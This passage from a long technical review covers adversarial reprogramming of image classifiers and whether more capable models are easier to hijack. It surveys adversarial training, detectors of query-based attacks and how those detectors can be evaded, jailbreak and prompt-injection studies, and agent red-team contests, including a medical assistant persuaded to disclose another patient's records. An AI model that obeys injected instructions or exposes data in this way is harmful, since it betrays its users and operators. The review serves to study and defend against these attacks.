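Here the plain CNN fits the prediction well. Its loss on the original task also falls with depth, from 1.11 to 0.97 to 0.86. The ResNet is the exception, because its loss on CIFAR-10 rises slightly with depth and its loss on the original task barely changes.

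Chung and colleagues attribute the supposed failure of the plain CNNs to the condition that nobody can check. But their evidence concerns a different condition, the similarity between the original and new data, which they find is weaker for plain CNNs than for the other two.

With a frame, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 7% to 16%, and random guessing gives 10%. The loss fell with depth in some cases, for example from 18.4 to 5.9 for VGG networks. But if this is cross-entropy loss, as seems likely from the values, a model that gave each class a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. The deeper networks were still mostly wrong, but with less confidence, which is weak support for a theory of successful reprogramming.

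Frames can work on CIFAR-10 despite these failures, since Elsayed and colleagues got 59% to 69% accuracy with frames that had nearly 200 times as many values. Chung and colleagues' networks were also much smaller, and their output mapping may not have been trainable. Their main text describes it as a linear matrix, but their diagram shows an identity matrix, which pairs the first old label with the first new one and so on.

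In an appendix, they placed plain CNNs of one to four layers on top of CLIP's image network, a ResNet-50 that stayed frozen throughout. They trained each CNN on ImageNet-10, froze it too, and then looked for a program. From one layer to four, accuracy on ImageNet-10 rose 13 points, from 52.4% to 65.4%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a frame rose only 1.4 points, from 46.6% to 48.0%, with 50.1% at two layers and 49.5% at three. The fully connected input layer did slightly better, rising from 48.5% to 51.5%.

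### Depth and size

Larger networks are not always easier to reprogram. The 2018 experiments included three ResNets that share a design and a training set and differ mainly in depth. Accuracy on ImageNet rises with every increase in depth, but reprogramming accuracy peaks at 101 layers on CIFAR-10 and ordinary digits, and falls with every increase in depth on the counting task.

Some of these differences are small, and Elsayed and colleagues report no repeated searches that would show how much the results vary. On CIFAR-10, the gap between 101 and 152 layers is small enough to be due to chance, given 10,000 test photographs. The safest reading is that 50 layers were too few for the best CIFAR-10 result and that more than 101 brought no clear benefit.

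A deeper network doesn't give the attacker a larger input, and all three ResNets received the same frame. This is one reason to expect no simple relationship between a network's size and how easily it can be reprogrammed. Fort's attacks on language models support this, because control over the output grew roughly with the length of the activation vectors he could change, and much more slowly than the number of weights. Small networks can also be usefully reprogrammed. The speech networks that Yang and colleagues reprogrammed had only 200,000 to 300,000 weights, and the program had about 16,000 values.

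Studies that compare networks of very different sizes usually compare networks trained on different data as well. In Cai and colleagues' study of output mappings, replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNeXt-101 raised the average accuracy over twelve tasks by about 9 percentage points with an iterative mapping and by about 16 with a trained output layer. But the ResNet-18 was trained on ImageNet and the ResNeXt on Instagram photographs, so the gain may come from the size, the training data or both.

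### The same network with different training data

Zheng and colleagues better separated the effect of training data from that of model size by training one design, AlexNet, on several data sets. The version trained on ImageNet reached at least 90% accuracy on both Arabic and Chinese digits, while the versions trained on one kind of digit got less than 50% on the other.

The more closely related training data therefore did much worse. If similarity of subject were what mattered, learning to read one set of digits would prepare a network better for reading another than learning to recognise animals and vehicles. ImageNet has far more images than the digit training set, and they are far more varied, with 1,000 labels instead of ten. The most likely explanation is that this variety leaves the network with many different responses for a program to use, although the experiment can't separate the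 effects of the number of images, their variety and the number of labels.

Closeness between tasks seems to matter more in the speech experiments. Yang and colleagues trained the same network design on different sound collections, including AudioSet. The networks trained on short voice commands were the easiest to reprogram for time series. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because voice commands last a second or less, like many of the time series. These networks also had the lowest error on their original task, so the quality of their original training may also be a reason.

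CLIP is the clearest case in which broad training seems to help. In Chung and colleagues' experiments, frames reached 47% to 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with CLIP and only 7% to 16% with the small networks it replaced. This evidence is not conclusive because the networks also differ in other ways, including that CLIP's image network is much deeper.

A single program can't necessarily use everything a large pretrained model has learned. *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single program has limited learning capacity. The usual method trains it on all the text descriptions of all the classes at once, so it may fail to capture different aspects of them, such as shape, colour and texture. If this is right, part of the limit on reprogramming large models comes from the program, and a better model alone won't remove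 that part.

### Where programs help least

When a new task is close to the original one, a frozen network can already do well on it, and a program may add little. On a ResNet-18, a linear probe outperforms a program with a trained output layer by 14 points on cat and dog breeds, but the program outperforms the probe by 17 points on street-view digits, which look very different from ImageNet photographs.

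Distance from the original task doesn't reliably predict this either. Traffic signs also look unlike most ImageNet photographs, but the probe does 14 points better on them, partly because the frame shrinks the sign.

A better original network can also raise a program's accuracy while lowering a probe's. On street-view digits, replacing the ResNet-18 with the larger ResNeXt lowers the probe's accuracy by 14 points but raises the accuracy of a program with an iterative mapping by 6. The larger network's features are less suited to digits without reprogramming, but a program can make better use of them.

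## Whether adversarial training prevents reprogramming

Adversarial training is one of the most common defences against adversarial perturbations. It alters some of the training images in ways that raise the network's loss, then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. If this works, slight changes to an image don't change the network's answers. A program is also a change to the input, so one might expect the same training to stop it.

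Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed an Inception V3 that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. It then classified 97.52% of the MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 97.53% for the ordinary Inception V3 after reprogramming, a difference of one digit in 10,000. The search for a reprogramming input ran for 100,000 steps on the adversarially trained network and 60,000 on the ordinary one, but the longer search used smaller batches, so it processed only about 25% more images.

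The researchers gave three likely reasons why the defence failed. The attacker wants the network to do a new task rather than make a specific mistake. A program can be large, while the perturbations in adversarial training are small. A defence learned on ImageNet photographs may not carry over to digits inside a noisy frame. They did not test these reasons separately. The attacker's goal probably matters least, because a network unaffected by any small change to its input would also be unaffected by a small program, whatever its purpose.

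### How the network was trained

For the training method, Elsayed and colleagues cite *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which describes three adversarially trained versions of Inception V3. The perturbations came from a single gradient step:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(gradient of the loss for the least likely label)

The procedure finds the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for image x, computes the input gradient for that label once, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that makes the label more likely. ε was at most 16/256, about 6% of the pixel range. Elsayed and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 77.6% for their network. The closest match is the version trained only on perturbations made for itself, at 78.0%. The other two versions, which also trained on perturbations made for other networks, had 76.4% and 75.8%.

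A network can do well in this kind of training without becoming robust. Its loss can curve so sharply around each training image that a single gradient step points in a poor direction. Tramèr and colleagues found this in an adversarially trained Inception V3. Single-step perturbations made it mislabel only 26.6% of test images, compared with 69.6% for the ordinary Inception V3. But when they moved each image a small random distance before taking the gradient step, without increasing the total size of the change, it mislabelled 64.8%. Training on perturbations from other networks did not fix this weakness against an attacker who has the weights.

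The search for a program takes tens of thousands of steps and starts from a frame that looks nothing like a photograph, so sharp curvature near photographs should hardly slow it down. Stronger adversarial training methods build each training perturbation over several gradient steps. According to *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), networks trained this way resist both single-step and multi-step attacks but take much longer to train. Elsayed and colleagues did not test such a network.

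Their new task was also easy. MNIST pixels are almost all black or white, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white makes a digit classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. A network could ignore every change of 6% and still recognize the digits.

### What robustness can guarantee

Suppose that a network gives a photograph z the same label however anyone changes it, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. This is enough to defeat the most hidden form of the attack, in which Elsayed and colleagues added a faint mixture of digit and program to one fixed photograph. The input for digit x is

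z + α · s(x)

where s(x) holds the scrambled digit and the program, with values between −1 and 1, and α sets how faint they are. If α is no larger than ε, every digit produces the label of z. With ten equally common classes, the attacker gets 10% right, and no amount of searching or relabelling can improve on that.

This guarantee has two gaps. First, it holds only for photographs at which the network is stable, and the attacker needs just one where it is not. Elsayed and colleagues picked their photograph at random and suggested that an attacker could optimise the choice. Second, the guarantee covers only the top label. If a service returns all 1,000 probabilities, these may still shift slightly from digit to digit while the top label stays the same, and a fitted output mapping could use those shifts to tell the digits apart.

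When the program is faint and the digit is clearly visible, a network that is stable around the padded digit gives it the same label with or without the program. With a fixed mapping, the program therefore doesn't change the accuracy. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, accuracy without a program was usually close to chance. Adversarial training on ImageNet makes a network stable around photographs, but the network may not be stable around a digit on a blank background, so this has to be measured.

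Stability within ε does not guarantee that a network will resist reprogramming by a visible frame. The frame's values can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, over padding that is 0. The training perturbations were limited to 16/256 of the pixel range, which is 0.125 on this scale, so the frame can change a pixel by up to eight times as much.

Robustness can also limit an attacker who uses a visible frame, by making the network insensitive to fine details of the new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a task in which the class depends on the brightness of one pixel. If the difference between the classes is smaller than ε, a robust network can't tell them apart. The same holds when a program p is added. If x and x′ belong to different classes but differ by less than ε, and the network is stable around x + p, then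 x + p and x′ + p get the same label. Digits from different classes differ by far more than ε, so MNIST is a very poor task for revealing this effect.

### What the first-order account predicts

Zheng and colleagues' linear approximation gives another reason to expect some resistance. To first order, the worst change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss on image i by ε‖gᵢ‖₁, where gᵢ is the input gradient. Adversarial training therefore minimises roughly

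ℓᵢ + ε‖gᵢ‖₁

which penalises large input gradients. The fall in loss that the approximation predicts for a program is proportional to the size of these gradients, so if adversarial training halved them and left the gradient alignment r alone, it would also halve the predicted fall.

The prediction is uncertain because adversarial training penalises gradients for ImageNet labels on photographs, while a program depends on gradients for the mapped labels on framed images. Adversarial training might also raise or lower r. Salman and colleagues cite several studies that found better-behaved gradients in robust networks, which could mean that the gradients of different images agree more.

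The 2018 result does not contradict the first-order account, because single-step training did not shrink the gradients of Inception V3. On ImageNet images, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average gradient size of 0.17 for the adversarially trained network and 0.10 for the ordinary one. A fair test of the prediction needs a network that remains robust against stronger attacks.

### Programs on strongly robust networks

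Such a test appeared in 2023, with an extended version in 2025. In *Exploring Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind *You Only Reprogram Once*, searched for programs on robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. They used eight new tasks, with random and iterative output mappings. For three of the tasks, they also report results for ordinary networks of the same designs.

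The table shows test accuracy in per cent with the iterative mapping. The last column gives the share of the robust network's correct answers that stayed correct after an attack on the programmed image. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. ViT-S is a transformer that classifies images.

| New task (classes) | Frozen network | Ordinary | Robust | Correct answers surviving attack (robust) |
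|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers (102) | ResNet-18 | 29.0 | 18.9 | 40.7 |
| Flowers (102) | ResNet-50 | 26.2 | 17.7 | 34.4 |
| Flowers (102) | ViT-S | 77.5 | 14.3 | 21.6 |
| Traffic signs (43) | ResNet-18 | 52.9 | 17.5 | 69.0 |
| Traffic signs (43) | ResNet-50 | 53.9 | 17.6 | 74.4 |
| Traffic signs (43) | ViT-S | 61.0 | 21.1 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | ResNet-18 | 25.1 | 11.6 | 65.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | ResNet-50 | 38.9 | 11.5 | 60.8 |
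| CIFAR-100 (100) | ViT-S | 34.2 | 11.3 | 50.2 |

In every row, the robust network's accuracy is between a third and four fifths lower than the ordinary network's. The robust network also does worse with a random mapping, where accuracy on traffic signs is 47.1% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 12.4% for a robust one.

Adversarial training also seems to lower reprogramming accuracy on digits, though the evidence comes from comparing separate studies. On street-view digits, the robust ResNet-18 reached 34.5% with an iterative mapping, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 75.2% in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is probably fair, because the two studies' results for ordinary networks on flowers and traffic signs agree to within about a point. The gap of about 41 points is much larger than the one-digit difference that Elsayed and colleagues found.

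Even strong adversarial training doesn't prevent reprogramming. Robust networks reprogrammed to classify 43 traffic signs scored 17% to 21%, while guessing evenly would score about 2%. On satellite photographs with ten classes, the robust ResNet-18 reached 59.2%.

Li and colleagues attacked only the images that the network had classified correctly. For traffic signs, that was 17.5% of the test images, and 69.0% of those survived, or about 12% of the whole test set. They also used a single-step attack, the kind that overstated the robustness of Inception V3, although these networks may not have the same weakness. Programs on ordinary networks had essentially no robustness under the same attack, so the program itself seems to contribute little robustness. In *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), one universal pattern trained to protect an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave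 an accuracy of only about 18% under a multi-step attack.

### Why robust networks lose accuracy

Li and colleagues blame the decision boundaries, which they say are more complex in robust networks and so harder for a program to work with. They tried to loosen these boundaries by putting the network's 1,000 outputs into random groups, keeping the highest score in each group, and mapping the groups to the new labels. The paper's formula describes T groups, but an earlier version, *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting* (2023), uses T = 3 for 102 kinds of flower, which makes sense only if T is the number of outputs in each group.

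Merging raised the robust ResNet-18's accuracy from 17.5% to 20.2% on traffic signs and from 16.6% to 23.0% on cat and dog breeds. It also helped most of the ordinary networks and closed very little of the gap. If the boundaries were the main obstacle, one would expect a larger gain, though merging outputs at random is a crude way to simplify them.

Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard information that the new tasks need. Salman and colleagues' results count against this as a general explanation. They ran linear probes on robust and ordinary ImageNet networks for twelve new tasks, using the best design and level of robustness they found for each task. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet itself but had higher average accuracy on all twelve tasks, although some differences were not significant. They reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, against 81.3% for ordinary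 networks, and 81.2% on CIFAR-100, against 60.1%.

The two experiments differ in how much of the input the new image fills, which might matter a great deal. Salman and colleagues enlarged every image to the size of an ImageNet photograph, so each CIFAR pixel became a block of pixels, which they note makes the classes easier to separate. Li and colleagues kept CIFAR-100 images and traffic signs at 32 × 32 pixels, where a detail covers few pixels and a robust network may treat it as noise. Laying a program over an enlarged image would test this explanation. Doing so improved accuracy for ordinary networks in Cai and colleagues' experiments, and it should help robust networks more if the explanation is right.

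The probe results also suggest a way around adversarial training. An attacker who receives all the output scores can train an output layer on them, much like a probe. Robust networks are at least as good as ordinary ones for this, so adversarial training might not hinder such an attacker and could even help. This is an inference, since Li and colleagues tested only one-to-one mappings, with and without merged outputs. Adversarial training looks more useful for services that return only a label.

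### Detecting the search for a program

An operator can also try to detect the attack instead of making the network resist it. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* covers attackers who can query the network but don't have its weights. To estimate each gradient, such an attacker sends an image and dozens of copies, each nudged in a random direction, and compares the losses. Ordinary users rarely send so many near-identical images.

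The detector uses a small network to turn each query into 256 numbers, which it stores. It raises an alarm if a new query's average distance to its 50 nearest neighbours among the user's stored queries falls below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary queries would trigger a false alarm. After an alarm, the operator blocks the account and the attacker has to open another.

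The detector can raise at most one alarm for every 51 queries. Against programs for two medical image tasks, on AlexNet and ResNet-50, it raised 83% to 97% of the possible alarms, so the attacker would have lost between 779 and 2,266 accounts per attack. An attacker can lose fewer accounts by finding the program on a different network whose weights are public, then refining it with a few queries to the target. Against this method, the detector raised 68% to 89% of the possible alarms and the attacker would have lost 73 to 461 accounts, while the attacker's accuracy was about the same or slightly better.

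The study did not test an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to avoid it, and it assumed unlimited memory for stored queries. It also covered only the search for a program. A finished program might be detectable too, because every query contains the same pattern. With an MNIST digit in the middle of Inception V3's input, about 99% of the pixels are identical from one query to the next. Monitoring cannot detect the search if the attacker runs it entirely offline on a copy of the network.

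Detectors of this kind can also be attacked. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes an attack that needs few resources to target Blacklight, a detector that compares queries using a fast approximation. The attack makes nearly identical queries that look different under the approximation. The paper's own detector adds randomness to the comparison and also checks how the network's output probabilities change from query to query. It caught up to 100% of the malicious queries from four standard attacks, with false alarms on at most 6% of ordinary queries, but those attacks change the label of a single image and do not search for a program.

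## Whether latent general capability invites hijacking

Latent capability is what a model can do when it gets a suitable input but doesn't do in ordinary use. The ImageNet classifiers had it before 2018, because frames that would make them count squares existed before anyone looked for one. If models gain latent capability as they grow, they might also become easier to hijack. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

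1. The more varied a network's responses to its inputs, the more tasks an attacker can steer it to.
2. Larger networks with broader pretraining have more varied responses.
3. So more capable models are easier to hijack.

### The premises and the classifier evidence

Two results fit the first premise. Zheng and colleagues found AlexNet far easier to reprogram after training on ImageNet than after training on a single dataset of digits. Englert and Lazić's collapsed networks fail at many new tasks no matter which program is used.

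But a network can have varied responses without having learned anything. Random networks can classify digits with about 90% accuracy once someone sets their normalisation layers. So the first premise is about the variety of a network's responses rather than its capability, and an untrained network can still be worth attacking for easy tasks.

The second premise holds only sometimes. Extra depth, for example, gave no consistent advantage among the ResNets. Englert and Lazić therefore want to separate the effect of a network's architecture from that of its training, so that people who want to prevent reprogramming know which one to change.

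The conclusion is also vague, because "easier to hijack" can mean several things.

### Existence, cost and usefulness

A hijacker needs an input that produces the behaviour, a way to find that input with reasonable effort, and a reason to want the behaviour. Capability affects each of these differently.

Whether some input can make a network do an attacker's task depends on the task. Even some random networks can be reprogrammed to read digits, so capability matters little there. For a hard task, such as finding a flaw in a large piece of software, no input will get a good answer from a network that can't do the work. In principle, then, an attacker could hijack a more capable network for more tasks.

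A more capable model might respond to simpler requests, which would make a hijacking input easier to find, or it might be better at recognising an attack, which would make one harder to find. This part of the argument needs experiments.

The clearest effect of greater capability is to make a network more useful to hijack. A hijacked network that can only count squares is of little use to an attacker. Elsayed and colleagues expected hijacking to be more serious for recurrent networks, which can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker would need inputs for only a few simple operations, such as adding one to a counter, and could then combine them into programs for other tasks.

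An attack pays when

V · P(n) > n · c

where V is the value of a success, P(n) the chance of succeeding within n attempts, and c the cost of one attempt. Suppose a new model halves P(n) but triples V. It resists attacks better than the old one and is still the more attractive target.

### Programs written in plain language

Inputs that reprogram a network are easier to find for language models. Finding a frame for Inception V3 took 60,000 steps of gradient descent and required a copy of the weights. Developers train language models to follow written instructions, so an operator who wants a translation service can write a sentence describing the job and place it before each customer's text. The sentence serves as the program, and the operator needs no gradients or output mapping.

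This is ordinary use, but it becomes hijacking when the person who writes the instructions is not entitled to set the task. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that replaces the operator's instructions with the attacker's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in an email, document or web page that the model will read while it works for someone else.

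Some of these inputs are universal, as frames are. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) point out in *Jailbroken* that an attacker can build a jailbreak without knowing which request it will accompany. Unlike frames, jailbreaks tend to make sense to a human reader.

A model receives the operator's instructions and the attacker's text as tokens in one sequence, so it has difficulty telling them apart. It could avoid injection by ignoring all instructions, but then it would be useless to its operator.

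### What a theorem about bad behaviour assumes

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions a short prompt can always bring out a model's bad behaviour. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ produces badly behaved text, P₊ produces well-behaved text, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. After a prompt s, the odds that the model continues like P₋ instead of P₊ are

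α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

A prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ raises the odds of bad behaviour. If the odds start at about α and each sentence of the prompt multiplies them by about e^β, they are about αe^(βn) after n sentences and exceed 1 once n passes about log(1/α)/β.

The full theorem gives a sufficient length of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences, where ε sets how nearly the model's behaviour must match that of P₋. From experiments on Meta's LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε = 0.1, that comes to between one and seven sentences.

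The problem is hard to train away because the required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the bad source becomes less likely. With β = 6, making that source a million times less likely adds only 2.3 sentences to the required prompt. Generating 100 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence.

But the theorem makes strong assumptions. P₋ must produce bad output on average after every possible prompt, and must stay distinguishable from P₊ by at least β per sentence however long the text gets. This is close to assuming that the model contains a consistently bad persona with some fixed weight.

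The theorem doesn't cover a model whose next sentence is harmful with a probability of one in a million, whatever came before. Such a model can misbehave, but no prompt can make it more likely to. If each sentence is simply good or bad, P₋ must produce a bad one more than half the time, so n bad sentences in a row have a probability of more than 1 in 2ⁿ under P₋. Under the model, that probability is 1 in 10⁶ⁿ, and no fixed α above zero is small enough for every n. The theorem applies only if bad text makes more bad text likely, which is often true of real language models because they adapt to their context.

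Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to give answers that people prefer. They couldn't extract P₋ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its output as the prompt. The original model's answers turned disagreeable within a few sentences, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The result supports the mechanism, but a change of attitude is much easier to bring out than a completed task, and the theorem's score measures how bad each sentence is, not how competent.

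The prompt length doesn't depend directly on model size either, but capability could affect it through α, the behaviour's weight in the model, and β, how easily the behaviour can be singled out. In one measurement by Wolf and colleagues, β was about five times larger after RLHF than before. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. For the prompt length to stay the same, log(1/α) would also have to grow fivefold, so a behaviour with a weight of 1 in 100 would have to fall to 1 in 10 billion. A more capable model might also have a larger β if it can identify the kind of document it is continuing from less text, but they did not test this.

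### Capabilities that safety training doesn't reach

Wei and colleagues argue more directly that capability can outpace safety. They trace jailbreaks to two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Objectives compete because a model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the first two. Generalisation is mismatched because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having been trained to refuse requests in that form.

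*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that neither cause of jailbreaks disappears as models get larger. Competing objectives come from what training rewards. Mismatched generalisation may get worse, because each new skill gives an attacker another way to phrase a request, and attackers can combine these. Ten ways to disguise a request make 45 pairs and 120 triples.

They tested 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests that the developers' own testers had collected. The table gives the percentage of requests that got an on-topic answer from the two OpenAI models.

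| Attack | GPT-3.5 Turbo (smaller) | GPT-4 (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3 | 3 |
| The strongest role-play prompt | 97 | 75 |
| A hostile system prompt (the operator's instructions) | 88 | 53 |
| Request written in an encoding | 3 | 34 |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100 | 100 |

The encoded requests are the clearest case of capability creating a weakness. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them, so 91% of its answers were neither a refusal nor a useful reply. GPT-4 could read the encoding and answered a third of the requests. But GPT-4 was harder to attack with role play and hostile system prompts.

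So scale changed which attacks worked, but we can't tell from the table which model was weaker overall, because both failed on every request once the attacker could choose among the 28 attacks. The models also differ in more than size. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5. A difference of 22 points is only seven of the 32 requests.

Narrow safety training protected Claude v1.3 against role-play attacks but not against others. It refused every request made through role play, even a harmless control request, but at least one of the 28 attacks worked on each harmful request. On a larger set of 317 requests not used to design the attacks, at least one of three of the strongest attacks succeeded on 96% of requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

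These percentages are weak evidence of how useful the answers were, because Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success without scoring its quality. They did think the answers often looked informative and accurate.

### Prompt injection and scale

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. One task tested prompt injection. Each of its 1,000 prompts told the model to repeat or capitalise some sentences without following any instructions inside them, and gave a few correct examples. The last sentence contained a command.

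The contest covered models trained with between 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. The smallest did badly because they couldn't do the copying. Loss fell until about 10²¹ operations, by which point models could follow the pattern, then rose in every model series. Among the largest models, loss was highest in two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had fine-tuned using people's ratings or preferences. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that models had become better at following instructions, including ones they should have ignored.

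This is the most direct evidence for the argument that latent capability invites hijacking, but it is old and still indirect. The score was the loss on the correct continuation, not how often the model obeyed the injected command. If the probability of the right word falls from 99% to 90%, the loss rises tenfold, even though the model still normally gets the word right.

Some trends in the contest also reversed at larger scales. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks recovered in large enough models. On prompt injection, McKenzie and colleagues saw performance improve with scale and then decline. They warn that a trend among small models may not hold for larger ones, so this decline may not continue.

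Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran a more controlled study in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). They used Pythia models, which share a design and training data, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights, and Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. They fine-tuned most of the models as classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam, then searched for a short string of tokens that changed the answer when added to the text. An attack counted as a success only if the model had been right beforehand, so weak models' ordinary mistakes didn't make them look fragile.

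Larger models were more robust on some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion weights did worse than one with 124 million, and on comparing the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Results for the Qwen models were similarly mixed. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't guarantee robustness, but their results don't show that size reliably reduces it either.

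They also measured how much computation the search took. Larger Pythia models took more search steps to attack, while Qwen models of different sizes took about the same number. Every step runs the model, so larger models always took more total computation to attack.

These attacks are closer to ordinary adversarial perturbations than to programs. The search made a separate string for each text and only needed to produce a wrong label. The results are therefore better evidence of how easily a model makes mistakes than of how easily an attacker can make it do a new task. An attacker who writes plain instructions also avoids most of the computation that a search requires on a large model.

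### Attacks on agents

Hijacking can do more harm when a model works as an agent, using tools such as email, a browser or a database. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which the security company Gray Swan paid people to make agents break their rules. In one successful attack, a user persuaded a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records. The attack was worthwhile because the assistant had access to those records.

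A later contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), focused on indirect injection. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, with at least one success against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Here too, some strategies worked broadly, succeeding in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

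Developers now publish similar figures in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The table shows how often an indirect injection succeeded within 15 attempts. Its figures come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, as reported in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
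| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

Anthropic has an interest in this comparison. TechFeed reports that the company developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and that the test has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score. The outside partners make the figures more credible than those from a purely internal test, but a developer that helps build a test may be better prepared for it.

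The table doesn't fit the simple argument that capability makes hijacking easier. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 less than half as often as against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol was about as vulnerable as GPT-5.5. Vulnerability differs much more between developers than between successive models from the same developer, which suggests that what a developer does about injection matters more than the general ability of its models.

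Within the GPT-5.6 family, the most capable variant, Sol, was also the most robust. This is probably the closest the card comes to a comparison that holds the developer and generation fixed, and it is evidence against the argument.

### How much the test matters

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. Where the sources separate results with and without extra safeguards, the next table gives the success rates without them.

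| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public contest | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark in the Opus 5 card | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, with an attacker that adapts | 7.03% | – |

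The second row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The figures for Opus 4.6 and for adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on Anthropic's system cards.

Opus 4.6 has the same weights, and so the same latent capability, whether it is writing code or using a graphical interface. Yet attackers failed in all 200 attempts when it was writing code, and succeeded more than three-quarters of the time when it was using a graphical interface. The setting can therefore add far more risk than latent capability does.

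The success rate on one attempt reflects how easy a working input is to find, while the rate after many attempts comes closer to measuring whether one exists. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would almost always succeed, but this happened only 63% of the time. Some scenarios are therefore evidently much harder to attack than others. On the graphical interface, all 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 failed in about a fifth of cases.

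As with frames on CIFAR-10, a failed search doesn't prove that no working input exists. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent and typical, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The result covers Anthropic's own software, so protections outside the model may also have contributed. According to the same article, OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

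### Capability as a defence

A model needs to understand what it reads to tell the operator's instructions from an attacker's. It has to notice that a sentence in an email is addressed to it, that the sender has no authority to give orders, and that the order doesn't serve the operator's purpose. A model that understands text better should be better at this, if its training rewards it.

Howe and colleagues found some support for this. When they tested safety-trained Qwen models on harmful requests, larger models were consistently harder to attack. They also found that, on several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given success rate but more total computation, because each round required more.

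In larger models, the defence also transferred better to new positions. After training against strings at the end of a text, they resisted strings inserted near the end better than smaller models did, but no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. This is weak protection for an agent that reads web pages, because an attacker may control where the string appears.

The attacker still had the advantage, since attacks succeeded more often when both sides doubled their computation. For example, if the attacker's required computation grew with the square root of the defender's, doubling the defence would force the attacker to use only 41% more. Howe and colleagues found that this advantage shrank as models grew, and that defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continued. They measured it on classifiers with up to about 12 billion weights, so extending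 it to large agents is speculative.

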